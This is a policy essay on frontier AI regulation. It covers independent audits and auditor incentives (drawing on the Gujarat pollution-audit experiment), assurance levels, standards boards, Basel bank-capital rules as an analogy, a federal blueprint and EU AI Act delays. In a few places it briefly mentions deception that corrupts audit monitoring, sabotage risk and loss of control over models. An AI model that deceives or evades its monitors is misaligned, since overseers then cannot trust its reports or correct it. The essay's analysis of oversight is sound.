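*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should judge both compliance and adequacy. It also notes that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, so an auditor judging adequacy can rely on little except competitors' practices and the auditor's own opinion. Illinois's auditors will mainly check compliance, while the FRONTIER Act's would also judge adequacy. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months.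 The different intervals make sense because a company's procedures change slowly, but it may release several models in a year.

An audit can also be accurate but miss risks outside what the auditor examined. A company may have a well-guarded public model and a riskier internal one that nobody showed the auditor. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or its public service may be secure while the computers that store its model weights are not, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company.

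### The Gujarat experiment

All of this assumes that the auditor reports truthfully. The best evidence on when auditors do so comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state's highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases.

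Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they could lose for a false report, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

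- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

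The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also favoured numbers that would attract no attention, putting 73% of plants just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it). The engineers found only 19% in that range.

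| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings actually just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't hired them, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

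Pollution also fell at the plants with assigned auditors. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were lower by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this, since it ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under one and a half times.

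A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They also can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because all four were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, though, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the engineers as well.

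### Auditors whom AI developers choose

AI developers mostly choose their own auditors. Under the White House accord, for example, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the most obvious incentive to lie. But an auditor may still expect a company to hire someone more lenient next year if this year's audit is harsh.

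A simple calculation shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose a client provides a share s of an auditor's income, and an honest but damaging report would lose that client. A lenient report keeps the client, but with probability q somebody repeats the work and exposes the auditor, who then loses its accreditation and all its income. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly when

q > s

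If one developer provides 40% of the auditor's income, the chance of exposure has to be above 40%, so rechecking one audit in five isn't enough. Auditors in other industries often can't get more than 10% or 15% of their fees from any one client. An auditor with six equally large AI clients would get about 17% from each, and Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few companies. But if a public authority assigns the auditor and pays it from a pool, the auditor loses no future work by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of exposure is enough.

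The Gujarat remedy would work better for checking compliance than for judging whether a standard is adequate. An inspector can rerun a test or compare a release date with an approval record, much as the engineers repeated a pollution reading. But two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a danger threshold is too high, and a bonus for matching the second opinion would reward guessing it. Reassigning auditors at random every year would also waste effort, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

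Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. The White House accord has no penalty, so even a truthful auditor might change little unless the company's directors, customers or insurers respond to the findings.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from three weeks of outside testing to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of AI evaluation groups, universities and think tanks, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how far to trust an audit's result. The dates and costs are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

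| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What could escape notice | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; selected documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff across the company | Hidden training runs; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
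| 3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and surprise visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

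Level 1 already existed in January, and the proposal counts the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. At that time, level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 looked infeasible. All the later dates depended on early investment.

The levels don't correspond exactly to compliance and adequacy, because an auditor can examine either question lightly or thoroughly. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful evidence about the model but not much evidence about whether the company follows its framework, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and can confirm that managers followed the release procedure for a particular model. A law that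 requires developers to follow their frameworks therefore needs something close to level 2 to be enforceable. A level 2 audit priced at $1 million would cost the smallest developer that the state laws treat as large about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. This floor is modest and leaves the Gujarat problem partly unsolved, because their proposal requires auditors to be paid by someone other than the company only from level 3 upwards. At level 2 it relies on disclosed contracts, limits on dependence and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. But they call payment by developers a danger at every level and say the industry should make progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

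Level 4 is for cases where the examiner has to assume that the company, or its government, is trying to cheat. The proposal's main example is an agreement between the United States and China on minimum safety standards. Each government would want to know that the other wasn't training a forbidden model in secret, which a questionnaire or friendly visit couldn't establish.

Audit results also go out of date, because a company can change a model's filters or connect it to new tools in an afternoon. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

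### A board to write the standards

Auditors who judge adequacy need a standard that somebody keeps up to date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing fixed audit standards for AI is harmful as well as insufficient, because it produces a growing number of inconsistent documents that soon go out of date.

They give several reasons to expect this. ChatGPT changed its underlying model and learned to handle images within a year, so an audit standard written for the original would have missed much of what the later product could do. Larger models may gain abilities that nobody predicted. Other people can also make a model more dangerous without changing it. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, and earlier audits hadn't tested for this.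 Better tools for designing biological molecules could similarly turn a harmless programming model into a dangerous one.

The proposal calls for a permanent board that develops audit methods and keeps revising them. Auditors would examine a company's development process, from data collection to monitoring after release, as well as the finished product. For example, a developer could record the capabilities it expects a model to have before training it, and an auditor could then compare the prediction with the result. A large discrepancy would show that the company doesn't understand its system well enough. The board would also promote a safety culture like those in aviation and nuclear power, and would include people whom AI systems harm as well as those who profit from them.

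Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body with more power over the auditors. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. This "auditor of auditors" would accredit audit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access, the nearest equivalent to the engineers' visits in Gujarat.

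The Gujarat evidence suggests that the power to inspect auditors matters more than the power to write better standards for them. The pollution limits there were clear, and auditors misreported compliance anyway. AI needs both powers, because its limits aren't clear. But a board that kept changing the standards would reduce the certainty that makes a baseline useful to companies, which have to plan their testing months ahead. The accounting board keeps the goals of an audit stable and lets the methods change, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

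### Who should do the checking

Hardly anyone now argues that developers should check their own compliance without outside review, but people disagree about who should be mainly responsible for checking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists proposals for licensed private verifiers, a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders stationed inside AI companies. It warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of hiring software, for instance, seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

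#### The companies

Developers know their systems best, employ many of the experts and can test a model at any time without giving outsiders access. They will always find most of the problems through internal checks because they see the most. But the employees who find a danger work for people who want to release the product. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the usual example of the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

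An industry body could make checks somewhat more independent of the developers being checked. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, using the American securities industry's self-regulator as a model. That regulator works under a government agency and can punish its members. An AI industry body without such backing would have the same weakness as the chemical industry's early Responsible Care program, whose members largely assessed themselves.

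#### Accredited private verifiers

Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, wants a government to set the outcomes and license competing organizations to decide how to measure them. In the version described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, AI companies would choose whether to take part, and would gain a trusted label and "legal clarity" if they did. Private firms can pay more than a government and change their methods faster. Dividing the work among several firms also keeps any one institution, including the government, from controlling all oversight of AI.

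Competition among verifiers could improve their methods, but they would be competing for the business of the companies they judge, as Gujarat's auditors did. The risk of leniency grows if passing an audit also protects a company in court, because the company then gains more from a lenient verifier. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many existing assessors are small and could come to depend on AI companies for money. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

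A pool needn't be expensive. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a share of their regulators' costs, and a similar levy could pay for audits. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, and the regulator had a fifth of the audits repeated at the same price, the annual total would be $12 million.

#### Government examiners

Government examiners don't depend on developers for repeat work. They can have legal power to demand evidence, and they may have access to classified information about weapons that private auditors can't see. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

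Most people working on private verification in the United States think the government is too slow for the job, and Irwin adds that they expect politics to interfere with its staffing and funding. States have even smaller budgets. The federal government's secret testing framework gives critics another reason for doubt. These are arguments against leaving everything to officials, but officials might still be able to choose the auditors, hold the money and recheck a sample of the work, which is a much smaller task.

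#### Confidentiality

An auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights or carry one developer's methods to another. This risk favours internal checks, but only somewhat, because companies don't always keep their own secrets safe. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. To reduce the risk from external audits, auditors can work on the company's premises, use monitored computers or divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets.

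Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators especially badly, and suggests using cryptography and special hardware to fix this. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, in which protected chips run the test without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. So far they have used it only on small models that aren't in commercial use.

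#### The shortage of auditors

All of these plans need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for AI companies. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one." The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says few outside organizations can assess these models rigorously and securely.

Requiring strict independence makes the shortage of auditors worse, because many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor's supervision. They would also train university researchers, who have many of the skills and could use the income. Even so, a law that required thorough audits before there were enough auditors would push those available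 to cut corners.

The shortage affects government at least as much as private firms, since government usually pays less. It is also a reason to use both. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that the bill she was drafting would have the government do some of the checking while private verifiers built up their staff.

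## How a baseline is raised or goes out of date

Even an honest auditor can only hold a developer to the requirement in force, and lawmakers may have written that requirement for much weaker models. Bank regulators have long faced this problem. They agreed on an international minimum for bank capital in 1988 and have revised it several times since, partly because banks found ways to meet it without becoming safer.

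### The 8% minimum

A bank's capital is roughly what its assets are worth minus what it owes. If a bank has $100 million in loans and bonds and owes $95 million to depositors and other lenders, it has $5 million of capital. It can lose that much and still repay everyone. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. Depositors and taxpayers may bear the losses if the bank fails.

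The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors write common standards, has no legal power over any bank. Its 1988 agreement, now known as Basel I, called for capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. According to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the committee's host, the Bank for International Settlements, members wanted to make banking more stable and to stop countries with low requirements from giving their banks a competitive advantage. Almost every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the standard, including countries outside the committee.

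Risk weighting means that a bank counts only part of the value of a safer asset. Euromoney's *Basel I* gives weights of zero for government debt, 50% for mortgages and 100% for corporate loans. For an invented bank, the calculation looks like this:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
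| Corporate loans | $40 million | 100% | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $60 million |

The bank needs 8% of $60 million, or $4.8 million. With $5 million of capital, its ratio is 8.3% and it passes.

These weights were easy to check but crude. A loan to a failing company had the same weight as a loan to a sound one, so a bank could take more risk without adding capital. It could also raise its ratio by changing what it owned. If this bank replaced its corporate loans with mortgages, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $40 million and its ratio would rise to 12.5%. It would still have $5 million to cover losses on $100 million of assets, and its exposure to a fall in house prices would double.

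### How weak banks reported strong ratios

From 2001, American rules gave top-rated securities made from mortgages a weight of only 20%. The bank in the example could replace its $40 million of mortgages with $40 million of these securities and cut its risk-weighted amount from $20 million to $8 million. The lower weight made sense only if the ratings were right, and many turned out to be badly wrong.

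Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, let large banks calculate many of the weights with their own models if their supervisors approved. The committee had a good reason: banks knew far more about their borrowers than a few fixed weights could capture. Lawmakers give much the same reason for letting AI developers write their own safety frameworks. But banks gained from models that produced low weights, and much of the data for these models came from years when few people defaulted.

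Suppose the bank's model gives mortgages a weight of 15% and corporate loans 60%. Its risk-weighted assets are $6 million plus $24 million, or $30 million, so it needs only $2.4 million of capital. If it keeps its $5 million, it can report a ratio of 16.7%. If it cuts its capital to the minimum, losing 3% of its assets would ruin it.

The British mortgage lender Northern Rock received permission to use its own models in June 2007. In July it announced a 30% dividend increase, and in September customers queued to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock ran out of funding rather than capital, so the models didn't cause the run by themselves, but because of the approval, its managers believed they had capital to spare. The US investment bank Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11% on 10 September 2008 and filed for bankruptcy five days later.

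### What Basel III added

The committee agreed on the first part of Basel III in 2010 and the last major parts in 2017 and 2019. It kept the 8% minimum but changed much of what surrounds it:

- Common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, up from 2%.
- Banks need a further buffer of 2.5% in common equity, and a bank that uses it must limit dividends and bonuses. Supervisors can require another buffer during lending booms, and the largest banks pay a surcharge in extra capital.
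- Under the leverage ratio, high-quality capital must be at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, whatever the risk weights.
- Under the output floor, the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its own models can't be less than 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas give.

The next table applies these rules to the same bank. It assumes for simplicity that the standard formulas still give $60 million.

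| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 8% × $60 million | $4.8 million |
| Own model without a floor | 8% × $30 million | $2.4 million |
| Own model with the output floor | 8% × $43.5 million | $3.5 million |
| The same, plus the 2.5% buffer | 10.5% × $43.5 million | $4.6 million |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × $100 million | $3.0 million |

The bank now needs slightly less total capital than under Basel I, but the capital must be of higher quality. At least $3.0 million must be common equity, up from $1.2 million.

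An AI regulator could use something like the output floor. Developers would keep their own tests and capability thresholds, but they couldn't reach conclusions much more lenient than a common test would support. For example, if a model completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, its developer would have to add safeguards even if the developer's own test suggested that the model was harmless. This limits the damage from a self-serving test without making every developer use the same one. It works only where a sound common test exists, and there isn't one yet for biological weapons.

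### Slow adoption and an American reversal

Banks were supposed to start applying the final standards in January 2022, but the committee delayed this to 2023 because of the pandemic. According to BIS, by mid-2026 the output floor was in force in about 85% of the committee's member jurisdictions, and the new rules on trading risk in just over 40%. BIS expects adoption to be nearly complete in the first half of 2027, almost ten years after the 2017 agreement. The floor also rises in steps until 2028, when it should constrain about a quarter of large international banks (*Basel III output floor set to bind 25% of large banks*).

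Countries have slowed one another down in adopting common minimums. JD Supra reports that Britain postponed its rules from January 2026 to January 2027 to wait for more clarity about American plans. A common minimum reassures a country only if its main competitors adopt it too, so each country has a reason to wait for the others to adopt it first.

American regulators have reversed direction on bank capital requirements. In 2023 they proposed rules that would have raised common equity requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banking groups. The proposal failed because of opposition from Congress, banks and members of the Federal Reserve's own board, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A 2024 version would have meant a 9% increase for the largest banks (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge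 Framework* (2026)). In March 2026 the regulators proposed cuts instead. Together with changes to stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession, these would lower requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for other large banks and 7.8% for smaller ones (ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026)).

The proposals also differ on the output floor. The largest American banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk, so they would need no floor for it. They could still use their own models for trading risk, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the floor wouldn't apply to those models, unlike in the European Union and Britain.

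The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records the governors' debate and their 6–1 vote to seek comments. Michael Barr, who dissented, counted more than 20 material departures below the Basel standard and feared "a race to the bottom". Michelle Bowman, who led the work, argued that the most significant departure, dropping banks' credit models, would mean higher capital charges for American banks than for their foreign peers. The staff said the package as a whole would still be stricter than Basel.

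Barr and the staff could both be right. American requirements were above the international minimum, so regulators could cut them and still meet it overall. An international minimum does not stop countries with higher standards from lowering them towards it. Barr's objection is stronger for trading risk, because the United States would drop a protection that the committee had agreed on, and other countries might do the same.

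The Federal Reserve adopted the stress-test changes on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. The changes include averaging each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), which makes requirements steadier but slower to respond when a bank gets into trouble. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the board should vote on the final capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

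#### Numbers that drift

Two smaller disputes at the March meeting were about how a rule's effect can change while its text stays the same. Governor Christopher Waller pointed out that Bank of America was the world's largest bank in 1930 with $6 billion in assets, the size of a community bank today. A fixed dollar threshold therefore covers more banks as the economy grows. The proposals would adjust some thresholds automatically. Waller wanted the adjustments to follow the size of the economy instead of consumer prices, while Governor Lisa Cook preferred to measure the largest banks against the financial system.

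California's $500 million revenue threshold for large AI developers will drift in the same way. A compute threshold becomes too broad as cheaper chips push more developers above it, and too narrow as better training methods let dangerous models stay below it. Automatic adjustment could correct one problem only by making the other worse.

The other dispute concerned short-term borrowing from financial markets, which lenders can stop renewing in a panic. Regulators had meant it to supply 20% of the score that determines the largest banks' surcharge. It supplied about 30%, because the banks depended on this borrowing more than expected. The March proposal would bring the figure back to 20%. Barr disagreed because he thought the higher figure meant that the danger was larger than regulators had believed. The staff emphasized that such borrowing had been stable as a share of the banks' total assets.

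An AI regulator could face the same choice. If twice as many models as expected crossed a capability threshold, developers would probably call the threshold too low, and safety campaigners would say it had worked.

### Devices for changing a baseline

Lawmakers can plan for change when they write a baseline. Each of the usual devices can leave it too rigid or too weak.

| Device | How it works | How it errs towards rigidity | How it errs towards weakness |
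|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A regulator must reconsider the rule at fixed intervals | Companies must follow an outdated test until the next review | A new danger also waits for the review, which may change nothing |
| One-way ratchet | The requirement may rise but not fall | A mistaken requirement stays in place | Regulators start low because they can't reverse an increase |
| Sunset clause | The law expires unless lawmakers renew it | Lawmakers renew it unchanged to avoid reopening every dispute | Lawmakers can't agree, and the requirement disappears |
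| Delegated technical standards | The law states an aim, and an agency or standards body writes the details | A slow body leaves old tests in force | Late details leave nothing specific to enforce, or companies dominate the drafting |
| Emergency power | Officials can act at once against a danger that the rules missed | Officials stop a harmless model or punish a company they dislike | Officials hesitate, or the order lapses too soon |

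Review cycles are hard to match to the pace of AI development. Anthropic released the two models in the earlier calculation of AI progress 134 days apart, and at that pace a two-year cycle would cover about five releases. A shorter cycle would help but leave regulators less time to collect evidence and companies less time to adapt. Lawmakers can avoid some reviews by writing a conditional rule, which takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model completing the 32-step attack. Such a rule imposes little burden while models remain too weak to trigger it.

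### The ARI blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) is a blueprint for a federal law that combines all five devices. The law would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Its duties would apply to models a developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

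Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber ability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, including large influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of control over a model

A regulator could add to this list, but only Congress could remove anything from it. For each risk, the framework would explain how the company tests for it, why those tests are sufficient, what result triggers safeguards and when the company will notify the government. It would also state the conditions for stopping development or release.

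Under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, a developer can set its thresholds as high as it likes. ARI would have the regulator set minimum standards for every framework and update them on a fixed cycle, using companies' commitments, government analysis, independent research and the results of inspections. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of everyone in a later cycle rather than just averaging what companies do. Government examiners would check whether developers followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. Private verifiers might later help check whether developers followed their frameworks, but they wouldn't judge whether the frameworks were adequate.

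Developers would report quarterly on how much of their research is automated, using measures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of results that a person checks. They would report any major change within four business days. These reports would be confidential, but the government would publish periodic summaries.

Under the blueprint, the federal rule would be a floor for state law. Complying with it would satisfy a state rule on the same conduct only if the federal rule was at least as protective, and compliance wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

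#### Coverage

The two thresholds exempt small companies but could soon miss dangerous models. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill in the summer of 2024. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law.

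ARI avoids part of this problem by counting a company's total training costs for the year, including failed runs and experiments. The regulator would also have to review the compute threshold regularly, and should eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. But the blueprint doesn't include a similar review of the $100 million threshold, and a developer has to meet both conditions to be covered, so an efficient company that spent $80 million would be exempt however dangerous its model was.

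#### Emergency orders

Senior officials named in the law could halt development, internal use or release, order particular safeguards, or recall a model. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ended. The court could extend the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

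The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. Under the blueprint, that order would have lapsed after three days unless the government had gone to court. Judges would then have to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence very quickly. An order would also lapse if the court were slow, which would protect companies from indefinite orders but could allow a dangerous model to be released by default.

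#### Nine years

The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI. In 2017, nine years before the blueprint, Google researchers had only just published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the updating would therefore have to happen through the regular reviews.

The sunset also affects bargaining. The three-year limit on the ceiling in Congress's June draft would have pushed companies to negotiate a replacement. When a floor expires, by contrast, companies that want fewer duties gain from a deadlock. ARI's plan reduces that advantage by leaving states free to pass stronger laws, which would remain in force after the federal law expired. But if the federal law worked well, states might not pass stronger laws, and its expiry would leave a gap.

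### Whether a minimum should ever fall

ARI's standards could "never fall below a level already set", but the blueprint allows regulators to relax technical requirements as safety research improves, provided that this doesn't reduce the public's margin of safety. Suppose a standard requires eight weeks of testing and leaves a 1% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If a new automated test leaves the same 1% chance after one week, the regulator could adopt it. It is sensible to protect the margin of safety rather than the methods, because regulators would otherwise have to keep obsolete tests.

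A standard that was wrong from the start is a harder case. Suppose everyone believed that the eight weeks of testing left a 1% chance of missing a flaw, but researchers discover that the chance was always 5%. If the existing margin is taken to be 1%, the regulator has to demand much better tests. If it is taken to be 5%, a new test that leaves a 5% chance is allowed. The blueprint doesn't specify which margin counts, and companies and campaigners would probably take the question to court.

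A standard can also prove too strict because the danger was smaller than people thought. If "safety margin" means the chance of harm, the regulator could then relax the tests, since weaker ones would still keep the public as safe as intended. If it means the chance of missing a flaw, the strict tests would stay until Congress acted or the law expired.

A simple calculation shows when a strict ratchet is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a standard is too strict, and C the yearly cost of keeping it if so. Let q be the chance that lobbying would weaken a sound standard if the law allowed it, and H the yearly harm from weakening it. If regulators without a ratchet would correct every mistake, the ratchet does more good than harm when

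(1 − p)qH > pC

If q is 30%, H is $2 billion and C is $1 billion (all invented values), the ratchet is better when the chance of a mistake is below 37.5%. A duty to protect model weights from theft probably meets that condition, because few people expect it to turn out to be pointless. A numerical limit on biological risk probably doesn't, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk well.

Evidence from banking supports both sides. A ratchet would have blocked the American cuts of 2026, which Barr would presumably have liked. But Waller argued that some of the earlier increases were accidental, because dollar thresholds stayed fixed while the economy grew, and a ratchet would have made those increases permanent.

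A ratchet can also discourage improvement. Soviet factory managers who exceeded their production targets often received higher targets the next year, so they learned to hold back. A developer might similarly hide a better safeguard to keep the regulator from making it compulsory. The incentive to hide it is weaker than the managers' was, because the new requirement would also bind the developer's rivals, and the developer would already know how to meet it. A leading company might even publicize an expensive safeguard, hoping that its rivals would have to adopt it.

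### Europe's late standards

Delegating the details works only if somebody writes them in time. Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing borrowers, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act describes these duties broadly, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the details in harmonised standards. A company that follows those standards is legally presumed to comply.

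In 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and were still drafting late in the year, although most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until some months after the standards were ready, but no later than a final date. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

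Companies complained, fairly, that they would have had to redesign products without knowing what counted as compliance. But because committees took longer to agree, people whose job or loan applications go through an AI system have to wait longer for protection. The Commission's first plan would also have given opponents of the duties a reason to delay the standards, and many of the experts who write standards work for the companies that must follow them. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

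The EU AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself when standards are late, but lawmakers moved the deadline instead. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was less delayed. Independent experts drafted it in under a year and finished about two months late. They consulted widely but didn't need the agreement of national standards bodies, so they could settle disputes themselves.

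Winter and Bullock note that regulators can revise many of the Act's annexes and procedures but not its core definitions. For example, the duties attach to models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has produced a new one that carries the full set of duties.

### The case for waiting

Winter and Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, want governments to avoid strict rules for now and prepare to regulate competently later. They argue that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what its dangers will be, and that governments have generally been bad at predicting technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated copying on digital recorders, was mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it, because people began copying music on personal computers. Rules are also hard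 to change once companies and agencies have built their work around them.

Winter and Bullock support reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, audits, government testing and better security for model weights. They also want agencies to hire more experts than they currently need and to have the power to update definitions. The burden on companies can be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, but that never took effect, would have required about five developers to each send the government an email every few months. The cost to governments could be very large, but Winter and Bullock think almost any amount is justified if it improves the outcome even slightly.

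Much of what Winter and Bullock propose amounts to a baseline. They would require disclosure and outside checks but wouldn't yet set performance levels. They differ from ARI mainly in deliberately leaving out broader emergency powers, because a government could use them against its opponents. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as an example of that danger.

Other scholars favor less intervention. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law on fraud, negligence and contracts can handle AI as it handled earlier inventions. In Dickinson's view, lawmakers lack the detailed and changing knowledge to write good rules for a specific technology, and large companies have the most influence over what they write. Agencies then stop updating the rules because the procedures for changing them become too burdensome. *Too Much Order, Too Soon*, from the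 law-and-economics blog TOTM, adds that even a non-binding political agreement can create "the wrong kind of certainty", because boards, investors and customers may treat it as the definition of responsible AI before anyone knows what works.

Courts can raise a standard without new legislation, as one did for tugboat radios in the T.J. Hooper case. But the court acted only because coal barges had already sunk in a storm, and its decision came four years later. Waiting for harm before raising a standard is acceptable when the loss is coal, but it works poorly for an engineered pandemic, after which there might be no company able to pay and few victims able to sue.

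The warning about capture is stronger, because banks persuaded regulators to accept the banks' own risk models, and AI developers supply much of the evidence for any minimum standard. But waiting also lets companies shape the rules. Without public requirements, they set the standard themselves, and they have already weakened some of their voluntary promises.

### Waiting while the models improve

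In an essay published on 20 April 2026, Winter and Bullock warned that an unprepared government might regulate too harshly or incompetently once it realized what was happening. Less than eight weeks later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market without published criteria.

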